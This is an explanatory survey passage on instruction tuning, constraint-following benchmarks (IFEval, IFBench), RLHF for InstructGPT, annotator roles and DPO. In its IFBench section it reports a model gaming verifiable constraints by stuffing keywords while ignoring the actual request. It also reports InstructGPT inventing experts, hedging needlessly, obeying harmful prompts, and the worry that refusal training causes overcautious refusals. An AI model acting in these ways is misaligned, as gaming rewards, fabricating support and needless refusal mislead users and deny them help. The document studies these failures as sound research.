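Webson and Pavlick mostly varied the prompts given to models that others had already trained. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked what models learn from instructions during instruction tuning. They first divided instruction-tuned models into those meant to generalise to unseen tasks (FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct) and those meant to generalise to unseen instructions (InstructGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna). The second group's training data has no clear division into tasks, and its models are tested on new requests of the kind users make. Alpaca, for example, was trained on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model and tested on 252 others.

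This division resembles the one between the two aims of instruction tuning, but it doesn't depend on whether a model was trained on preference data. InstructGPT learned from human rankings and Alpaca did not, yet they are in the same group.

Kung and Peng focused on the first group. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions, with between 10 and 800 examples per task, and compared the original task definitions with simplified ones. For classification tasks, the simplified definition listed only the possible answers. One original definition explains that the model will see a story with two possible middles and must choose the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified version reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, including all that call for free text, they deleted the definition.

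The model trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as the one trained and tested with the originals, on both classification and text generation. Kung and Peng got similar results when they repeated the experiment with T0's training data and with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They also tested Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, without further training. Classification scores are percentages of exact matches, and generation scores are ROUGE-L.

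| Model and test | Original definitions | Simplified definitions |
|---|---|---|
| T0 (3B), retrained with each kind, overall | 61.93 | 60.69 |
| LLaMA (7B), trained with each kind, classification | 59.19 | 56.61 |
| LLaMA (7B), trained with each kind, generation | 48.80 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca (7B), no further training, classification | 45.08 | 41.66 |
| Alpaca (7B), no further training, generation | 44.40 | 34.80 |

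Surprisingly, a model can write the right kind of text for a task that nobody has described to it. This is partly because the prompts in the main experiment also contained two solved examples, which could reveal the task. The experiment therefore shows that a definition adds little to a list of labels and some examples, not that the model cannot identify the task. T0's prompts normally contain no solved examples, so its result is harder to explain this way. The labels and the form of the input may have been enough to reveal the task to T0.

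Kung and Peng also kept the full definition but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one whose answer had the right form but was incorrect. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and correct examples had only a slight advantage at 200. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower scores, mainly on tasks such as completing the analogy "soda : can. water : ?", so the tuned models were evidently using those examples.

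### How much of the gain is answer format

If definitions contribute so little, the large gains from instruction tuning must come from something else. Kung and Peng compared their model with a baseline that picked at random from the valid labels for each classification task. This baseline scored 42.6%. The untuned T5 scored 12.78%, mostly because only 27% of its answers were valid labels. After T5 was trained on one example per task, 97% of its answers were valid and it scored 43%, about the same as the random baseline.

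With 200 examples per task, the score rose to 52%. Random guessing among the labels would account for about 30 of the 39 points gained in total, so a comparison with an untuned model greatly exaggerates how much the tuned one has learned about the tasks. The lightly trained model had the same average as random guessing, but it wasn't necessarily guessing, since it could have done well on some tasks and badly on others.

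The same problem can distort comparisons between tuned models. On this benchmark, T0 scored below the guessing baseline on classification because only about 65% of its answers were valid labels. Kung and Peng then used constrained decoding, which limits a model to tokens that lead to a valid label, and compared T0 with a Tk-Instruct model trained on ten examples per task.

| Model | Valid labels | Classification | Classification, restricted to valid labels | Generation |
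|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.65 | – | – |
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 | 51.31 | 27.36 |
| Tk-Instruct (770M) | 96.23 | 44.29 | 47.12 | 42.16 |

The restriction reversed the ranking of the two models on classification. This suggests that T0's poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions came partly from answering in the wrong form, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion about unfamiliar prompts. T0's score on generation stayed low because free text has no list of labels to restrict it to.

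Learning the output format is still useful, because a program that expects "1" or "2" cannot use a paragraph, even if it contains the right answer. But learning the format is much easier than learning to carry out any task from a description, which is the ability that high zero-shot scores seem to indicate.

Instructions may matter more in settings that Kung and Peng did not test. They trained no model with more than 7 billion parameters, relied mainly on one dataset, and did not test InstructGPT or any other model trained on human preferences. They also note that a pretrained model may already understand instructions to some degree, which their method would not detect.

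The Alpaca results hint at a difference between the two groups of models. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions at test time, Alpaca's generation score fell by 9.6 points, compared with about 3 for the LLaMA model trained with simplified definitions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Alpaca had not been trained with simplified definitions. Alpaca's classification score fell by only 3.4 points, but it had little room to fall because, at 45.08%, it was barely above random guessing.

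### New wording for a familiar task

Replacing a definition with a list of labels is a drastic change, but in ordinary use people ask for the same thing in slightly different words. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether tuned models can handle such rewording. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and in a smaller version of BIG-Bench. For each task, 12 students wrote the instruction they would use themselves. The researchers compared these with suitable general instructions from each model's training data, such as a request to pick one category for the following text. The test questions stayed the same, so only the wording of the instructions differed.

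| Model | Wording seen in training | New wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3B) | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++ (11B) | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca (13B) | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The average loss in the table is 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than five. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, but the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1 to 16.4 on tasks with several categories. Kung and Peng place Alpaca among the models that generalise to unseen instructions, yet both versions lost more than the other models. Training on tens of thousands of different requests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a new phrasing of a classification task.

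New wording also made results less predictable. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation on BIG-Bench question answering rose from 1.8 points with familiar instructions to 8.5 with new ones. Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found no sign that the gap between familiar and new wording narrowed with size. They leave open whether models of 175 billion parameters or more would do better.

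Some of the loss could have come from the students writing worse instructions than those in the published collections. A further test on seven BIG-Bench datasets suggests that familiarity mattered too. Sun and colleagues prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with instructions from its training data that were written for a completely different task but called for the same form of answer. When the task was to identify the language of a sentence, for example, the instruction asked which category a set of four words belonged to. On average, these wrong but familiar instructions produced better results than correct instructions with new wording. This fits Kung and Peng's finding, since the wrong instruction still indicated the form of the answer.

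A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* found a similar weakness in summarisation. CNN/DailyMail news articles were part of the training data for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, but its score on them fell from 41.5 to 32.3 when the instructions were worded in a new way. The scores are on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs.

Sun and colleagues' proposed remedy trains the model to give the same output for equivalent instructions. They add a few trainable vectors, known as a soft prompt, in front of the input and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then have GPT-4 paraphrase a sample of the training instructions, and adjust the vectors to lower the loss

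L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_KL

*L*_CE is the usual loss on the reference answer. *L*_KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities under a paraphrase differ from those under the original instruction, and λ sets the balance between the two. If "select the best answer" makes "C" likely and "pick the correct option" makes "A" likely, *L*_KL is high even if the model has seen both instructions before.

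On BIG-Bench tasks with new wording, the remedy raised the score of Flan-T5 (3B) from 51.9 to 53.7 and that of Alpaca (7B) from 42.9 to 46.6, with little change on familiar wording. This narrowed the gap between familiar and new wording but did not close it. Simply fine-tuning all of each model's parameters on the paraphrases made both models worse.

### Constraints that a program can check

All of these tests measure instruction following by whether the model reaches the right answer to a task. They provide little evidence of whether it obeys a request to use fewer than 100 words or to avoid a particular term. Human raters can judge this as part of an overall assessment, as InstructGPT's labellers did, but that is slow and expensive. Another model can act as the judge, but the results then depend on that model's accuracy.

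Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both by testing only constraints that a short program can check. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or an answer in the JSON data format. It leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone", for which there is no clear standard.

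To build the 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited each prompt by hand. Without the varied wording, a model could do well by recognising a fixed phrase.

A hypothetical prompt asks for a thank-you note to a neighbour who fed the cat, with no commas, ending in the exact phrase "See you on Sunday." The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, followed by "Thank you for feeding Milo all week. He has never looked happier. See you on Sunday." The note satisfies both constraints, but the introductory line contains a comma.

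IFEval scores this response in two ways. The strict check uses the text as written. The loose check also tries versions without the first line, without the last line and without bold or italic markers, and counts a constraint as met if any version meets it.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | Failed | Met |
| Closing phrase | Met | Met |
| Instruction-level score | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
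| Prompt-level score | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The instruction-level score counts individual constraints, and the prompt-level score counts prompts in which the model met all of them. Meeting every constraint in a prompt is never easier than meeting any one of them. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet both constraints in 81% of two-constraint prompts. The loose check can pass answers that break a constraint, for example when deleting a line brings an overlong answer under its word limit.

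Under the strict check in the original tests, GPT-4 met 83.57% of constraints and met every constraint in 76.89% of prompts. PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07%, though Zhou and colleagues caution that the two models are not directly comparable because they differ in size.

These figures don't measure whether the note is any good. A response containing only "See you on Sunday." would get full marks even though it thanks no one. IFEval is therefore a narrow test, but it measures something other benchmarks miss. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods of selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. The selected data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset consistently did best. The paper suggests that obeying constraints depends more on how much the training data covers than on its quality.

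### Constraints the model has not practised

Developers soon began training models on prompts generated from IFEval's list of 25 constraint types, and by 2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on the benchmark. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked how well models follow constraint types that were not in training, just as FLAN's developers had asked how well models do on unseen types of task.

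The IFBench benchmark adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 prompts, most of them built on real user requests. Some constraints are based on ideas from people who use language models, and others were written to cover skills such as counting, copying and formatting. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

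Scores on IFBench were far lower than on IFEval. In July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. A version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints.

The gap alone can't establish overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. Using only words of prime length, for example, would be hard for anyone, even with a lot of practice at word limits. They found better evidence by keeping the constraint types the same and changing only the numbers in them. For a limit on the number of sentences, they trained a model on values from 20 to 40 and tested it on values from 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than models whose training included the test range. Training on a range that extended beyond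 the test values worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

They also left whole categories of constraint out of training, much as Wei and colleagues had left out clusters of tasks. Leaving out letter-case or formatting constraints barely affected IFEval scores. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered scores the most, so training on other constraints was evidently a poor substitute.

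Training can improve performance on unseen constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraint types for training and rewarded the Tülu model when a program verified that it had met these or IFEval's constraints. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which contains none of the training constraints. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.

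But the trained model sometimes met the constraints while neglecting the request. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The response kept repeating the keywords and included no calculation. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, and the model from before this training was rated higher. When they added a reward for general answer quality, the IFBench score was only 30%.

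The best models' scores on IFBench have risen sharply since 2025. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of independently run tests, listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. Ai2, which created IFBench, reports that Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall model index. It is less clear how well the top models would handle a new set of constraints, because the IFBench constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, and developers may have trained on similar ones.

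*LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response and do not test whether it includes particular content. A customer-service manager might want the second paragraph of a reply to explain the refund deadline in under 40 words, with no length limit on the other paragraphs. LIFT provides a test and training data for constraints on content and on parts of a response.

For many such requests, no simple program can decide whether the response complies. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench, whose constraints also cover style and situation. GPT-4o-mini judges the FollowBench responses, so those results depend on a judge's opinion, which Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to avoid.

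## Human preference as a training target

A program can check whether a thank-you note contains a comma, but not whether a story is good. Labellers classified 45.6% of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data as text generation and another 11.2% as brainstorming. For such requests, Ouyang and colleagues used people's judgements as the training signal. The person judging could consider what the instruction says, what the user meant by it, what people would like to read, or what the model ought to do. These criteria can favour different answers, a problem that rarely arises with an entailment item.

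### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats following instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate goals. Following instructions literally can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Following intentions avoids this, but people can intend harm or be misinformed. Preferences inferred from behaviour include addictions, spite, and the low expectations of people used to having little. Gabriel also considers what a person would prefer if rational and informed, and what is objectively in the person's interest. He favours values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society, but must then settle which values to use and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*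 (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) sorts research on language models into three levels. At the level of instructions, which includes P3, Super-NaturalInstructions and the Flan 2022 collection, a model completes the tasks people give it, and its answers need only be correct in a narrow sense. At the level of preferences, which includes InstructGPT, the model must also do the task in a way people like, for instance with enough detail and without offensive remarks. Nobody writes these preferences down, so the model has to infer them from demonstrations or comparisons. At the level of values, developers write down principles and train the model to apply them. Yao and colleagues consider values the most promising goal, because comparisons cover a limited range of behaviour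 and sometimes contradict one another, which can make a model behave differently on similar questions.

InstructGPT doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because its developers wanted a model that acts as its user intends, and the scheme has no level for intention. The scheme also places supervised fine-tuning at the level of instructions when the responses come from existing datasets, but at the level of preferences when a labeller wrote them.

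The best-known principles at the level of values come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. These researchers at Anthropic call an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests.
- An honest assistant gives accurate information and doesn't misrepresent its own abilities. When it claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time.
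- A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness overlap. If failing to help someone counts as harming them, helpfulness and harmlessness are the same, and honesty follows from them as long as people value it. Askell and colleagues kept all three criteria for practical reasons, partly because separate names make it easier to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit.

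Ouyang and colleagues gave their labellers nearly the same criteria, but replaced honesty with truthfulness. Honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's beliefs, and they had no way to find out what a model believes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept honesty in its definition of an aligned assistant, but acknowledged that its techniques were "just scratching the surface" of the problem.

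Two prompts show where the goals differ. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone asking for help building a bomb to use against other people. Ouyang and colleagues asked their models, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?"

| Goal | The bomb | The socks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Give the plans | Give reasons |
| Intention | Give plans that work | Play along with a joke, or correct a real misunderstanding |
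| Preference | Give the plans if the user's preference counts; perhaps not if a rater's does | Whatever the rater likes, possibly a fluent answer that is false |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | Refuse politely | Explain that it isn't important |

When a user asks for help building a bomb, helping would follow the instruction and match the user's intention and preference. The assistant has reason to refuse only if other people's interests count too. Askell and colleagues point out that no AI can be fully aligned with two people whose desires conflict, so they accept that refusing makes the assistant less aligned with the person asking.

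The sock question harms nobody else, but the goals conflict over whether the answer should accept the user's premise. GPT-3 answered that eating socks gives a taste of "the essence of enlightenment". InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and that no hard evidence supports any of the theories. It invented the experts, though the reply sounds careful. Ouyang and colleagues think the model fails on such questions because few training prompts contained a false premise. Under their guidelines for the final evaluation, if a question asks why a politician went to jail and the politician never did, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

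### From rankings to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply the human judgements for InstructGPT. The researchers selected candidates using a screening test, which favoured those who agreed with them about which passages were sensitive, ranked outputs in a similar order to theirs, and wrote good responses to delicate prompts. The contractors then contributed to two of the three training stages.

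| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT's datasets for demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning contain about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively. Labellers wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom sent it plain instructions. Once customers could use a first model trained on demonstrations, their prompts supplied most of the other two datasets.

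In the second stage, a labeller ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since *K* responses contain *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together solved this.

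The reward model itself is a supervised model with 6 billion parameters whose final layer the researchers replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the number it gives to response *y* to prompt *x*. Let *y*_w be the response the labeller preferred and *y*_l the other one. The model turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers *y*_w:

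P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z})

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the model scores two bear stories at 1.5 and 0.5, the gap of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that the labeller will prefer the first. If the labeller does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way.

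The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would produce the same results as 1.5 and 0.5, so a score isn't a grade on a fixed scale. Before the next stage, the researchers shifted all scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

### Training the model to earn the reward

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The software draws a customer's prompt, the language model writes a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. No labeller has seen these new responses, so the reward model's score takes the place of a labeller's judgement.

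The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. If π is the model in training and π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as probable as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The change then improves the training objective only if the response scores more than 0.3 above the alternatives. The average logarithm of this probability ratio over the model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

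The penalty guards against the reward model's mistakes. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses written mostly by supervised models, so its scores for very different text may be unreliable, and reinforcement learning would train the language model to produce any text with an undeserved high score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, without the penalty, the language model could collapse into producing one high-scoring answer. The final InstructGPT models also trained on some pretraining text at this stage, to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks.

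### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions. To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying prefixes, and they kept the one with the highest reward-model score.

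The comparisons also show what each stage contributed. The models trained by reinforcement learning did best, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with the prompt, and plain GPT-3. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which might have given it an advantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Labellers also recorded specific faults, including made-up information. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising an article, they found this fault in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to prompt common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

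InstructGPT's results on harm were weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It also showed no improvement on tests for social bias. The pattern suggests that training made the model more obedient, which reduces harm only if the user wants harmless output.

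Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest model together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### The case for training on preferences

The method rests on the premises that predicting the next token is the wrong objective for an assistant, that labellers' choices can represent what users want, and that a reward model can predict those choices for prompts that nobody has labelled.

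Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the mismatch in objectives with a misconception that half the population believes. A language model should know about the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject. Correcting this mismatch may not require a new training objective. Askell and colleagues got a pretrained model to behave much like an assistant by placing 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before the user's request. The model often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed a refusal. Askell and colleagues doubted that this approach could go much further, because a model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant may also falsely imply that it can book a flight.

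Comparisons are not always the best correction either. Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate good examples and others to tell better examples from worse ones. Learning from comparisons worked much better when quality forms a scale, as with summaries, but only about as well as imitation when an answer simply passes or fails, as with code that has to pass a test. Preference data should therefore help a model more with the bear story than with the museum question.

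The premise about labellers is harder to defend, because they had to guess what customers wanted. They skipped requests whose purpose was very unclear, but for the rest they couldn't see where the answer would appear. They also agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. That doesn't mean they were careless, since the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in earlier work agreed at the same rate, and some pairs of responses are probably so close in quality that either choice is reasonable. But most comparisons were judged only once, so we can't tell from the data which disagreements came from such close pairs and which reflect a real difference in what people want.

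The labellers' choices also depended on what the researchers told them to prioritise. When labelling the training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because Ouyang and colleagues say these are what they really care about. The exception was an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was risky, such as medical advice or loan applications.

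Read literally, these guidelines would have a labeller rank working plans above a refusal of the bomb request in the training data, but below it in the evaluation. InstructGPT's win rates therefore measure it against a different standard from the one used in its training. The researchers left refusals for later work because the right behaviour depends on context. Toxic text, for instance, is useful to someone building a filter for it. They also feared that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. They named obedience to harmful instructions as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

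### New people instead of new tasks

The remaining premise, that the reward model can extend labellers' choices, is a claim about a different sort of generalisation from FLAN's. Wei and colleagues held out types of task, while Ouyang and colleagues held out customers, so their test prompts weren't necessarily new kinds of request. The bear story could count as new even if other customers had sent many stories about animals.

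The researchers also tested InstructGPT with a second group of labellers, who came from the same agencies but took no screening test and produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. In a separate experiment, the researchers divided the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had trained on and 50% for random guessing.

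The drop of 2.8 points is small, and 72.4% is close to the rate at which two labellers agreed, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as a colleague's choice would. This is good evidence that InstructGPT didn't just learn the quirks of individual contractors, but much weaker evidence about the public's preferences, because people hired by the same agencies for the same job are likely to judge alike.

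Only a handful of examples show how InstructGPT handles requests unlike those in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but when a French prompt asked for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. Asked about the purpose of a list in a short computer program, InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation, while GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but did not select among the outputs. They did not measure how well InstructGPT generalised to such requests, and they report that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with more careful prompting.

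A reward model can also overgeneralise from labellers' preferences. The InstructGPT researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began by explaining that nobody could predict this accurately because the cannonball's size, weight and density were unknown. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. A labeller who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question may not want the same caution elsewhere, but the comparison doesn't record the reason for their choice.

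### Whose preferences count

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a particular group and don't claim that it matches "human values". They identify several influences on the model. The labellers chose between outputs, but the researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which requests the model was trained on, and a customer's wishes can conflict with those of the people using its product. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its site for as long as possible. Customers weren't typical of the public, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

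Nineteen labellers answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, then American at 17%. A larger and more varied team would represent more people but would also disagree more, and a single reward model has to reduce that disagreement to one score. The researchers suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, judgements from labellers in that minority might deserve extra weight. They also propose models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences, though such models would still affect people outside the group.

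*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the wider population. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with, and it makes sense to test annotators against the designers' answers. If annotators have authority, they need to be a representative sample, and disagreement among them is not a sign of error.

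By these criteria, InstructGPT's labellers had a mixed role. They served as an extension of the researchers, who screened them for agreement with their own views, and as a source of evidence when they worked out what a customer meant. The procedure couldn't give them authority, because 40 contractors selected by a test aren't a sample of any public. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. Experts could then judge whether a medical claim is true, and a representative panel could decide what counts as offensive.

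Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic question of whether annotators hold the preferences they report. Decades of behavioural research have found that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In data on harmful content, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A routine decision about data quality can therefore determine a good share of what a model learns to treat as harmful, though the reversals don't show which verdict was right.

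Even a genuine preference may be a poor target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people click on links that do them no good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences can serve as a proxy for values but shouldn't be the goal. This objection applies less to InstructGPT than to a system trained on clicks, because InstructGPT's labellers compared answers under written guidelines. Their choices therefore reflected the guidelines as well as their own preferences.

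### Training on comparisons without a reward model

The three-stage method is cumbersome because it involves training several models and generating new responses throughout the last stage. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns directly from the comparisons, with a loss almost as simple as that of supervised fine-tuning.

The derivation starts from the same goal, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally the supervised model. For any reward *r*, the model π\* that best achieves this goal has a known form:

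π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of responses with a high reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so computing it is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both, it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss, with the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

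L_DPO = − log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The language model now acts as its own reward model. Its score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. At the start, this ratio is 1 for both responses, so their scores are equal and the loss is again 0.69.

Small changes to the probability of each token add up to a clear preference between whole stories. Suppose the two bear stories are 300 tokens each and β = 0.1. If training makes each token of the preferred story about 1.7% more probable and each token of the other about 1.7% less probable, the log-probability of the preferred story rises by about 5 and that of the other falls by about 5. The gap in implied reward is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again means a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

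Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger when the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks once the order is clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

In experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning with PPO, and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the main InstructGPT model, so these results alone couldn't establish that DPO would work as well for a large general assistant.

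DPO simplifies the mathematics, but the comparisons still come from labellers who may not want what users want. It also changes how the labellers' choices extend to new prompts. A separate reward model scores each new response the language model tries, whereas DPO trains the language model only on the fixed pairs in the dataset, so the language model alone has to generalise from them. The method works best if the responses in the pairs came from the reference model. For public datasets whose original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference.

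### Collecting and using preferences in 2025 and 2026

According to Coyne, reinforcement learning from human feedback was still the dominant method of this kind in 2026, and DPO was increasingly popular. The reward-model loss hasn't changed much either. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry objective standard and uses it to train reward models on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. These voters don't have to guess what somebody else meant, as InstructGPT's labellers did, but they may not be representative and they judge without shared guidelines.

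Other datasets record more about each judgement. MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has four annotations for every comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and mark whether their overall preference is clear or slight. This comes close to the separate dimensions that Coyne asks for, and can show when a response won because it was more helpful, despite being less truthful. But much of this detail goes unused. To imitate typical practice, *ResponseRank* picked one of the four annotations at random for training and dropped ties, which made up 26% of the annotations in the data it used.

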